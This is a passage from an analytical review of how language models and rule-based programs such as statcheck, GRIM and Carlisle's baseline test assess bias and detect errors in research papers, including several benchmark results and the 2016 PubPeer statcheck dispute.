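Language models have more trouble with RoB 2, a tool on which people also agree poorly. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) had four models from early 2025 rate 100 trials with RoB 2 and compared the results with published human ratings. Kappa for the overall judgment was between 0.06 and 0.13. When the models rated another 100 trials with Cochrane's older and simpler tool, kappa was between 0.27 and 0.39.

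Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained people typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, though the cannabis reviewers did much better with their own instructions. The models also failed in different ways, which kappa doesn't show. Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest kappa of the four but identified only 5% of the trials that people had rated high risk. The other three found more of them but also raised concerns about many trials that the human raters had passed. None of the models managed to retrieve the trials' public protocols, even after finding the registration numbers, and a rater needs the protocol to judge whether researchers reported results selectively.

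Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, obtained better figures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials. Averaged across the domains, it matched Cochrane's ratings 65.2% of the time and those of a new panel of three reviewers 74.2%. It took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for the reviewers. It may have matched the panel better partly because the researchers had refined its instructions on six other trials that the same panel had rated. Some errors were plain lapses. In one case, it extracted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the random list with a function in Excel, then answered that the paper gave no information on the method.

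The model also departed from RoB 2's rules for turning answers into a judgment, so the researchers applied those rules to its answers in a spreadsheet. For trials assessed on the effect of adhering to treatment, agreement with the panel rose from 55% to 95% on deviations from the intended interventions, and from 70% to 90% overall. But always answering "high" would have scored 95% and 100%, because the panel had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk in that domain and all 20 high risk overall. In the other domains, the gains ranged from zero to about nine percentage points.

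The test by Huang, Tang and colleagues, which used 201 trials for this part, gives stronger reason to keep the rules outside the model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 98.88% consistent in recognising when an earlier answer made a later question irrelevant, but only 45.13% of its assessments followed the rules from start to finish. Most of the loss came from one domain, deviations from the intended interventions, where its judgment followed from its own answers 58% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four domains. Multiplying the five rates gives 47%, so errors accumulating across the domains explain nearly the whole drop. The four raters in Minozzi's 2020 study also agreed least on deviations from the intended interventions.

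An ordinary program that applies the rules would remove this kind of inconsistency, but it would not correct wrong answers to the questions. The benchmark counts every departure from the rules as a failure, but some may have been defensible because RoB 2 allows justified overrides.

### Stating a grade from memory

The closest test of whether language models can assign GRADE-style grades is *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), in which 22 publicly downloadable models placed clinical claims on a four-level scale of evidence strength. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical estimator using the models' internal activations scored 71.8, where 50 is chance, but it relied mostly on the wording of the claims.

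The models were given only the claim, not the studies behind it. Nearly all the "correct" grades came from ranking single trials by an automated risk-of-bias score, which is very different from a GRADE panel's judgment. The result is a good reason not to rely on a small model's memory to judge how strong the evidence for a treatment is, but we can learn little from it about how a model would grade a body of evidence when given the studies.

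### When the human ratings are wrong

All these scores are calculated as if the human ratings were correct. Suppose 100 trials are each either at high risk of bias or not, and the human ratings are right about 80 of them. Machine A is right about 90, and its mistakes are independent of the human ones. Machine B was trained on the same people's earlier ratings. It is right about 80, and 15 of its 20 mistakes are the same as theirs.

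| | Right about | Agrees with the human ratings on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 90 trials | 74 trials |
| Machine B | 80 trials | 90 trials |

Machine A agrees with the human ratings on 74 trials, of which both are right on 72 and wrong on 2. It disagrees on 26, and the human ratings are wrong on 18 of those. A researcher who had only the agreement scores would choose Machine B.

Some real disagreements, however, have no right answer. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* traces some of the model's disagreements with Cochrane authors to different views of the same problem, such as a lack of blinding or a certain amount of missing data.

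Researchers can test whether noisy human ratings explain a model's poor score by comparing two independent sets of them. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared three overall RoB 2 ratings for each of 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses: one from the original review authors, one from a new panel that had not seen the original rating, and one from ChatGPT-o3. The review authors and the panel agreed on 54% of trials, the model and the panel on 46%, and the model and the review authors on 36%.

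If the model had been the most accurate of the three and had made its mistakes independently, it should have agreed with each human group more often than the two groups agreed with each other. Instead, it agreed with each less often. Human error therefore can't explain the whole result, unless the two groups shared habits that the model lacked. The sample is small, so the gap between 54% and 46% could be due to chance.

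The panel rated 11 trials high risk. The model and the original authors each rated five of those 11 high risk, so they had the same recall. But by the panel's standard, only five of the model's 17 high-risk ratings were correct, compared with five of the authors' six.

Agreement can also overstate how well a model grades evidence. Nyrhi and colleagues could not rule out that the published ratings were in their models' training data, in which case a model could repeat a rating without assessing the trial. Researchers can also adjust their instructions until a model does well on the same papers they then use to test it. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 studies covering 440 tests. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report finalising the set of test papers before refining their instructions.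 Some may have done so without reporting it, but readers can't tell which.

### Giving the same answer twice

Unlike rule-based programs, language models often give different grades when they receive the same inputs again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated 85.2% of its RoB 2 answers on a second run. For the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested, kappa between two runs ranged from 0.34 to 0.52, so a review team could get a different risk rating by asking again.

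AI systems can grade evidence consistently and still disagree with human reviewers. In the tests by Woelfle and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeated its PRISMA answer on 94% of items in a second run, more often than the two human raters agreed with each other, but it matched the human consensus on only 63%. Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on ROBINS-I, a risk-of-bias tool for studies without randomisation. Claude's ratings were consistent with one another but agreed poorly with those of human reviewers.

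Inconsistency can still help by showing which items a person should check. Woelfle and colleagues combined nine runs from their five models and kept only the PRISMA answers on which all nine agreed. Accuracy against the human consensus rose to 88%, about the level of a single human rater, but this left 74% of the items for people to rate. Nine independent raters would very rarely all make the same mistake, so the models' errors on the other 12% of the agreed answers were probably correlated.

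### Judgment about context

*Toward automating GRADE classification* advises against full automation because GRADE leaves room for subjectivity and requires raters to understand the context in which researchers produced the evidence. Huang, Lai and colleagues give the example of Cochrane reviewers who accepted that a trial had concealed the order of allocation, although the paper did not mention it. The reviewers reasoned that an experienced investigator and an established trial network had run the trial and had probably cut the details to save words. Someone who knows the field can make that inference, and it may well be right, but it also gives well-known researchers a benefit of the doubt that an unknown team with an equally careful trial would not get.

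Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a program makes such judgments visible. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists choices that a reviewer must specify for an AI tool, including the smallest difference that matters to patients for each outcome and the point at which high-risk studies dominate the evidence. For the exercise trials, a reader could then adjust the cut-off and see whether the grade changed. Guyatt describes the goal as "AI facilitated rather than AI taking over", and also wants AI tools to justify their key decisions so that a person can check them.

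This reply works well for thresholds, which are numbers anyone can inspect, but less well for indirectness, where the rater has to decide whether the patients in a trial are enough like the patients in the question. *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* describes a system that applied decision rules to indirectness, but two people first had to judge how indirect each study was. The rules made their judgments visible and applied them consistently, but did not replace them. Human oversight of a tool like GRADErater may therefore have to begin with the inputs, because a person who only approves the final grade would not have made the judgments behind it.

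## What did rule-based error checkers show about automated correction?

Programs that check papers by fixed rules have found errors in a large share of the papers they could read, but critics who reported such errors seldom got a correction. The programs don't need a language model. Most do arithmetic on numbers printed in the paper, so anyone who runs the same check on the same paper gets the same result.

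### Recomputing a p-value

Psychologists usually report a statistical test with three numbers. The test statistic measures how large an effect is compared with the noise in the data, and the degrees of freedom reflect how much data went into the test. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "significant" when p is below .05. The p-value can be calculated from the other two numbers, so a reader can check it without seeing the data.

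Statcheck, a free program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency. If the recalculated value falls on the other side of .05, so that the conclusion would change, the mismatch counts as a gross inconsistency.

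Statcheck allows for rounding. A paper might report t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, where 2.0 is the test statistic and 28 the degrees of freedom. The recalculated p-value is .055, which looks like an error. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because some of those values are below .05, statcheck doesn't flag the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. Statcheck could read results in 16,695 of them, from which it extracted 258,105 p-values.

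| | Any inconsistency | Gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

The rate of inconsistencies per article is much higher than the rate per p-value because a typical article contains many p-values. The Journal of Personality and Social Psychology had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest rates per p-value, because its articles reported so many tests. Counting flagged papers therefore makes authors who report more of their results look more careless.

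Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose, or they may have failed to double-check results they hoped for. Journals may also have been more willing to publish papers in which accidental errors made results significant. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

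When statcheck found an inconsistency, it could not identify which number was wrong. For example, if an author types F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001 when the test statistic was 12.03, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency, although the p-value and the conclusion are both correct.

Nuijten and colleagues compared Statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted, missing mainly those in tables and those with an extra number in the middle. It flagged 56 of the 775 p-values it read. Eleven of these flags concerned "p = .000", which is strictly impossible but which the human checkers had accepted. Another 11 were false positives, because authors had deliberately adjusted the p-values, as they should when they run several tests at once. Precision was therefore at most about 80%, or 61% if the "p = .000" flags also count as false positives.

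Nuijten and colleagues concluded that such adjustments were too rare to distort the survey, because only 96 of the 30,717 articles contained "Bonferroni", the name of a common adjustment, and nine contained the name of another. Their own 49 articles, which included the 11 adjusted p-values, cast some doubt on this. Those p-values may all have come from a few papers, but a search for two names probably misses many adjustments that authors describe in other words.

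### Means that cannot exist

GRIM, a test devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, needs only a mean and the sample size to check whether the mean is possible. If 20 people rate their mood in whole numbers, their ratings must add up to a whole number, but a reported mean of 3.48 would require a total of 69.6. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, because any mean that rounds to 3.48 implies a total of at least 69.5 and less than 69.7. The nearest possible means are 3.45 and 3.50.

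The test works best on small groups. With 20 people, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so a mean with random decimals would fail about 80% of the time. With 50 people it would fail about half the time, and with 100 or more practically every mean passes.

GRIMMER extends the idea to the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual values spread. The squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. If the 20 mood ratings had a mean of 3.50, which is possible, and a standard deviation of 1.20, the squares of the ratings would have to add up to between 272.1 and 272.6. No whole number falls in that range, so the pair fails. This calculation uses the standard deviation formula that divides by 19, one less than the number of people. If the researchers had used the other common formula, which divides by 20, a sum of 274 would fit and the pair would pass.

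A failed test therefore proves an error only under certain conditions. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five: the data are whole numbers, the mean is their plain average, the sample size is right, the number of decimals is known, and the rounding rule is known. Age often breaks the first condition because some researchers calculate it in fractions of a year.

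The second condition came into question in a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each man had given one rating per smell, and found several means in the experiments that seemed impossible. The experimenters replied that they had averaged two or three ratings, which makes more means possible, including some of those the critic had flagged. In the mood example, a mean of 3.48 would likewise be possible if each of the 20 people had answered three questions, because 60 answers that add up to 209 have that mean.

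The rounding rule mattered in a trial of relaxation for people with cancer. Two groups of 40 had mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77, and both fail GRIM by only 0.01. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which normally rounds up to 5.68. Cutting off the third decimal instead would give 5.67, and the same slip would explain 5.77. This harmless explanation covers only those two means. The journal later retracted the paper after critics raised concerns about its data and p-values.

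### Implausible baselines and tortured phrases

John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, developed a test for randomised trials. Chance decides who goes into which group, so before treatment the groups should differ in age, height and weight by about as much as chance predicts. Carlisle uses the means, standard deviations and group sizes in a trial's baseline table to calculate how probable the differences are. Groups can be suspiciously different or suspiciously alike, and those that are too alike may be a sign that someone invented the data.

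In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials from anaesthetic and general medical journals. Retraction Watch (2017) reported that he identified 98 trials, and that journals had already retracted 16 of them. Akst gives the number as around 80 in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed*. Carlisle thought some of the errors could be "plain simple mistakes" and that some of the research was probably falsified.

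Among 5,087 honest trials, chance alone would produce about five baseline tables with differences so extreme that they occur once in a thousand trials. The calculation also becomes unreliable if it treats related measurements as independent. Taller people tend to be heavier, so a group that happens to be taller will usually be heavier too, and the calculation can count this one chance difference as two.

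The Problematic Paper Screener, built by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches papers for "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". These typically appear when someone runs copied text through paraphrasing software to hide the copying. The screener has flagged thousands of papers, and volunteers read flagged papers before reporting them publicly. A list of phrases is easy to inspect, but it misses any phrase that nobody has added, and it also matches papers that quote the phrases to discuss them. Newer detectors of paper mills learn from examples instead of using a list.

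### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

In late August 2016, statcheck reports began to appear on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers. Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University and one of the survey's authors, had run the program on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted a report for each. Some authors felt denounced, according to PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals.

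On 20 October, the German Psychological Society's executive board objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that Hartgerink had screened papers without the authors' knowledge, that authors could not verify the results, and that they had no chance to comment before the reports went online. Removing an entry from PubPeer was difficult even after a flag turned out to be false, and by then the researcher's reputation had already been damaged.

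The board did not object to authors running statcheck on their own drafts. It wanted authors to see and answer any flag before publication, and it wanted PubPeer to remove false flags at once. It also said that nobody should use the program, even for research articles, until its false positive and false negative rates were clear.

The board drew on the work of the German experimental psychologist Schmidt (2016), who argued in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that the program is valid for only part of the psychological literature because it cannot handle corrected p-values.

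Five days later, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), who had conducted the survey, replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*. They pointed out that they had already compared statcheck with manual checking and published its shortcomings. They argued that no diagnostic tool is perfect and that nobody had found a bug that noticeably changed their estimates. They also saw value in discussing errors publicly and impersonally, because their letters to authors had not led to any documented corrections.

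Hartgerink (2016), who had run the PubPeer project independently, sent a separate reply on 27 October. Authors received an email when a report appeared and could comment on it only then. Hartgerink acknowledged that the version of statcheck behind the reports had misclassified one kind of test as another in 151 of 50,845 papers. He was rescanning the papers with a newer version and planned to post new reports. One research team learned from a report that it had given the wrong degrees of freedom and made a typing error, and a member of the team called the report a "great service".

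The board was wrong to imply that nobody had measured the program's accuracy, although the sample of 49 articles was small. But the developers' defence of their estimates did not answer the complaint about individual papers. Researchers surveying 258,105 p-values can estimate how many flags are false and allow for them, but this does not help an author whose paper is wrongly flagged.

The project was so large that even a low rate of such cases was serious. Suppose half of the 50,845 papers received at least one flag, as in the survey, and for 5% of those papers every flag was false. About 1,270 papers would then carry a public report of errors their authors had not made. An email sent when the report appears is better than no notice, but it gives the author no chance to correct a false report before it is published.

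### Three trials that share their data

Audit Clinical Evidence, a project founded by Matthew Jané and Kutenda Mvududu, checks clinical trials one at a time using GRIM, GRIMMER and similar tests. Jané and Mvududu (2026) explain in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* that they also compare each article with trial registrations, ethics documents and related papers. They send every audit report to the journal, publish it, and keep a public log of the correspondence until the journal decides.

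Their first report, *Audit of Abdelbasset et al. (2019)*, appeared in September 2026 and concerns three articles on exercise for depression in people with heart failure. The main outcome was the score on a standard depression questionnaire, and seven of the nine pairs of mean and standard deviation fail GRIMMER. The articles also share baseline characteristics and outcome figures, although they appeared as separate studies with three different ethics approval numbers. Seventeen reviews or meta-analyses have cited them.

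The benefit of exercise in these trials was about three standard deviations. In *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?* (2026), Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who blogs as Health Nerd, compares this with the effect of the drug Ozempic on body weight, which is about one standard deviation. Jané and Mvududu conclude that the articles are not credible and recommend that the journals retract them.

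GRIMMER alone would not justify that conclusion, because a few missing questionnaires, for example, would change the sample size and could make an honest result fail. Meyerowitz-Katz reports that the auditors tried every possible sample size, which answers this objection, and the shared data are a separate kind of evidence. Even so, Meyerowitz-Katz writes that nobody can say for sure whether the trials took place.

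### A label that inflated 19 meta-analyses

The second report, *Audit of Singh et al. (1997)*, is about a much older trial with a simpler fault. The researchers assigned 32 people with depression, aged 60 and over, to resistance training (17) or health education classes (15). Every table labels the figures in parentheses as standard deviations, but the researchers wrote in their Methods section that these were standard errors.

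A standard error measures how precisely a study has estimated a mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of 16 it is a quarter of the standard deviation. To measure a trial's effect, meta-analysts often divide the difference between the group means by the standard deviation, which lets them combine trials that used different questionnaires.

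Suppose each group has 16 people, the standard deviation is 8 points, and the trained group ends up 4 points less depressed. The standardised effect is 4 / 8 = 0.5, which is moderate. The standard error of each group's mean is 8 / √16 = 2 points. A meta-analyst who mistakes this standard error for the standard deviation gets an effect of 4 / 2 = 2.0, which is very large. If five other trials each found an effect of 0.3, this mistake would raise the plain average of all six from 0.33 to 0.58. Meta-analysts usually weight their trials, so the exact change would differ.

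Jané and Mvududu checked whether the figures in the original tables were standard errors or standard deviations. The published test statistics fit only if the figures are standard errors, and the participants' ages are impossible if they are standard deviations. Read as standard errors, the figures support an effect of at most 0.72 in favour of training on any measure of depression. Of the 24 meta-analyses that gave an effect for the trial, 19 gave a larger one. The median was 2.74 and the highest 5.04. Four meta-analyses, including a Cochrane review, gave exactly 1.75, which comes from treating the standard errors for one questionnaire as standard deviations.

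Reviewers who grade evidence by a fixed method can miss this kind of fault, because a rater can answer all of RoB 2's questions correctly without recalculating any numbers. But even without special software, reviewers who saw an effect of 5 should have gone back to the Methods section.

The trial also shows that an honest mistake can look much like fabrication. If a trial labels its standard errors as standard deviations, Carlisle's calculation greatly underestimates how much the groups should differ by chance. With 16 people in each group, the estimate would be a quarter of what it should be, so ordinary baseline differences would look too large to be due to chance.

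Jané and Mvududu count 110 "integrity violations" in the article and recommend retraction because the misreporting has contaminated so many later reviews. "Violation" is a strong word for what may have been one wrong label repeated throughout the tables. A correction might be enough under the COPE guidelines, because relabelling the tables would fix the most damaging error. The other problems strengthen the case for retraction, including five baseline p-values that no standard test reproduces and a subgroup mean that is impossible for its sample size.

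### What a fixed rule can settle

Stated rules made these disputes easier to resolve. The experimenters accused of reporting impossible means could name the assumption that did not fit their data. Schmidt could identify a class of results that statcheck mishandles. After learning of the confusion between two tests, Hartgerink could find every affected paper and replace the false reports. When a language model wrongly criticises a paper, there is usually no line of code to correct and no simple way to find the other papers it has misjudged for the same reason. The model may also give a different answer on a second run, as happened in the RoB 2 tests.

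These tools are open, but they check for only a narrow range of errors. Statcheck cannot distinguish an inconsistent p-value in a paper's central claim from one in a minor check, so a person has to decide whether the error matters. Neither statcheck nor GRIM would have caught the spatula error, because neither has a rule for multiplying a safe dose by body weight. A programmer could write that rule quickly, but only after someone had thought of the mistake.

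### How often corrections followed

Even a well-founded flag on a published paper often changes nothing. Meyerowitz-Katz has posted around a hundred comments on PubPeer, many about faults like those that led to retractions elsewhere, and editors have acted on fewer than 10% of them. This is one critic's tally, and some journals may still act, but the statcheck developers' letters to authors also produced no documented corrections. Journals retracted 16 of the 98 papers Carlisle flagged, but before Carlisle's results came out, so these retractions don't show that flags work. They suggest only that the method picks out some papers that journals had other reasons to distrust.

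The checkers are more promising when used before publication. Since the beginning of 2017, PsychOpen has run statcheck on every research article it accepts and asked the authors to correct any inconsistencies before the article appears. Carlisle also moved to checking trials before publication, and *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes the screening of trials submitted to that journal from February 2017 to March 2020.

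Incentives to correct errors are better before publication. The author has a good reason to answer a flag, and the editor can hold the paper until the numbers are consistent. If the flag is a false positive, the author has to explain this to the editor but doesn't face a public accusation. After publication, a correction takes up the author's and editor's time and may embarrass them, and the critic usually has no power to make either of them reply.

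## How well do language models find real errors in papers?

Recent language models find most of the errors that researchers plant in papers as a test. When people checked the possible errors that models flagged in an audit of published AI research, about five in six were real. It is still unclear how many errors the models miss in ordinary papers, because nobody has a complete list of those errors.

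Unlike statcheck and GRIM, a language model can check a sum, a step in a proof and the wording of a conclusion in a single reading. It can also flag any of these as wrong when it is correct. Many tests measure only recall, so they don't count these false flags.

### An audit of 2,500 papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the leading AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 listed objective mistakes in each paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. A second instance rechecked the list, removed items it judged false and marked any that might be "substantive". Both had instructions to ignore matters of opinion, such as whether the work was new or well written. Checking a paper cost less than 50 cents.

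The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 papers (99.2%) and an average of 4.66 per paper. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics. Members of the team examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. At that rate, about 1,950 of the roughly 11,650 flags in the whole audit would be false.

The precision could differ in the rest of the audit, because the team drew the 60 papers only from the 27% or so that had at least one flag marked substantive. The people judging the flags had also built the checker, so they had a stake in it. Still, an outsider could recheck a disputed formula much more easily than a disputed GRADE rating.

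False flags typically came from unusual notation or from faults in converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the model received a wrong version of a correct formula. Another paper precisely defined the letter Z as a list of probabilities, but the letter usually means something else in that field, and the checker reported an error. Anyone who opens the PDF can dismiss the first flag at once, but only someone who can follow the definitions can dismiss the second.

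An editor could not use the presence of a flag to decide which papers to look at, since 99.2% of them have at least one. The "substantive" mark is more selective, appearing on at least one flag in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

The number of flags per NeurIPS paper also rose, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the rise, but the number still rose when the team gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper. The 60 papers that people examined are too few to show whether precision was the same in every year.

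### Planted errors

Researchers can measure recall by planting the errors themselves. Bianchi and colleagues took five papers that team members had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. Over three runs, the checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%). If the checker also found 60% of the real mistakes in the audited papers, and 83% of its flags were right, those papers would contain about 6.5 real mistakes each on average.

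GPT-5 did much worse on FLAWS, a benchmark by Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the main claims of recent machine-learning papers and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. In one of the steps used to filter out easy errors, the researchers told each model that the altered papers contained a planted error and asked it to find the error. GPT-5 found 726 of its 1,358 remaining errors, and the researchers discarded those.

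The final benchmark had 713 errors. Five models each listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but it listed the planted error only 39.1% of the time and ranked it first only 9% of the time. The 39.1% is compatible with the 60% in the other test because Xi and colleagues deliberately kept errors that models had trouble finding. For the same reason, it is a poor estimate of how many errors a model would find in an ordinary paper.

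Language models have quickly become better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe a benchmark for studies of the effects of public policies, such as taxes and subsidies, in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They needed it because their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, too many for people to check. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

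The 99% recall applies to papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several, as most papers in the GPT-5 audit apparently did. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99%. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which results a person could safely leave unchecked.

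In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust, of the University of Southern California, published a similar test on reports of clinical trials. It extended a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read three reports without knowing that researchers had planted flaws in them, such as a faulty method of random assignment. The reviewers found 27% of the flaws. According to Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, the 15 language models in Rust's test found between 53% and 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found the most.

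The models could have seen the 2008 material in training. Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that, to reduce this risk, the team added trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. Geekweek reports that Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in the newer papers, but Гоменюк gives 99% as its score on serious errors. If Geekweek is right, memory is unlikely to explain the model's success.

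Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the results against a fixed answer key, without being told which model had written each review. They could have favoured Opus 5.5 if they more easily recognised flaws described in wording like their own. The key limits this risk, because the grader only has to decide whether a review mentions a particular flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also scored 94%. A slight bias could therefore have changed the ranking, but it could not have produced the gap of almost 70 percentage points between the best models and the human reviewers.

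In FLAWS, automatic marking agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. In six of the other seven, it credited a model with finding an error that the model had missed, so automatic marking may slightly overstate recall.

Scoring a review against an answer key also leaves out everything in the review that isn't on the key. A model that names every planted flaw and adds 20 false complaints has the same recall as one that adds none. The 27% for human reviewers counts only the flaws they reported. They may have noticed more, since people writing an ordinary review may leave out flaws they consider minor.

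A year earlier, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) reported less favourable results. It tested models using a checklist of what a trial report should contain. They could recognise items that a report had covered properly but could not reliably detect omissions or flawed methods. The newer models in the later test probably account for some of the difference. The tasks also differed, since the 2025 test required a judgement on every checklist item and the later one counted only planted flaws.

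### Errors behind corrections and retractions

Another way to measure recall is to collect mistakes that people have already found. The SPOT benchmark contains 91 errors from 83 papers. According to Xi and colleagues, its makers drew on papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv and on PubPeer discussions, and people annotated each error.

Jayaram and colleagues used part of SPOT to test Google's Paper Assistant Tool. They kept the mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, which left 29 errors in 26 papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and the full tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

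The tool first divides a paper into segments with a common theme, such as the experiments or a group of proofs, and gives more computing time to the harder ones. Review agents then examine one segment each, with the whole paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch references or theorems that the review agents invented.

Dividing the work among several calls to the model helps because a single call can reach its limit on reasoning before it has checked a long proof. In a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in abstract mathematics, the single call accepted a false claim. The full tool constructed a counterexample and showed that the paper's main theorem did not follow.

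The gain of ten errors is large, but the sample is small and Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision for this test. An AI grader decided whether each report described the known error, and one of the researchers audited every grade. The researchers warn against comparing their results with the 21.1% reported when SPOT first appeared, because the original grader was stricter.

Retraction notices are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and a tool that searches the web could find others. Exposure in training can't easily explain the gap between the single call and the full tool, since both used the same model.

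Jayaram and colleagues argue that running a model once on every arXiv paper would have caught more than half of these errors before submission. The test shows only that the model's reports would have mentioned those errors. Each paper's authors would still have had to pick out the right complaint and believe it, which is harder if a report also contains many false ones.

Author surveys give a rough idea of how many complaints are false. In trials at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, the tool reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts before the submission deadlines, and 857 authors answered a survey.

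| Authors who said that | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| The tool found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Many authors evidently found the feedback helpful even though they did not find most of it factually sound. This is reasonable for someone checking their own draft, because an author who knows why a step is valid can quickly dismiss a false complaint, and a single correct one may save the paper. But an editor who receives the same report about a stranger's published paper has to investigate each complaint or ask the authors to answer it.

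The surveys are weaker evidence than a direct count of false flags. They cover fewer than one manuscript in five, even if every answer concerned a different manuscript, and authors who liked the tool may have been more willing to reply. Both trials used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers have since tried to fix two common complaints, outdated knowledge and faults in reading PDFs, and are still working on cases where the tool rejects a valid proof.

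### Why the scores differ

The same model can look excellent or poor depending on how researchers chose the errors.

| Test | Errors | Best recall | How the choice of errors affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in the team's own papers | 60% | Six errors per copy, from simple slips to advanced mathematics |
| Xi and colleagues (FLAWS) | 713 planted by AI models | 39% | The filters removed errors that the planting model could find |
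| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Errors in policy studies | 99% | One error per paper, from a defined list of types |
| Rust's team | 14 types of flaw in trial reports | 96% | Familiar types of flaw in trial methods |
| Jayaram and colleagues (part of SPOT) | 29 in equations and proofs | 90% | People had already found every error |

Planted errors can leave traces that natural errors do not. If someone changes a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 but leaves the old figure in the text, a model can find the error by comparing the two. The misread formula in the spatula paper left no such contradiction. Xi and colleagues tried to avoid these traces by letting the model that planted the errors edit several passages at once.

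Detection rates also depend on which model planted the errors. In FLAWS, DeepSeek Reasoner found 39% of the errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 28% of those planted by GPT-5. GPT-5 may have invented subtler errors or been better at removing the easy ones.

A benchmark built from retractions tests models on real errors, but only on those that somebody noticed and that an author, editor or critic thought serious enough to act on. It therefore can't show whether a model finds errors that people overlook. The papers may also contain mistakes that nobody has recorded, and a model gets no credit for reporting them.

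For ordinary papers, researchers could estimate the number of missed errors by running two checkers, as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice.

Suppose one checker finds 50 real errors in a set of papers and another finds 40, including 20 of the same ones. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 50 errors, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, there must be about 100 in total. This method works only if the checkers miss errors independently. Two language models probably overlook many of the same errors, which would make the estimate too low.

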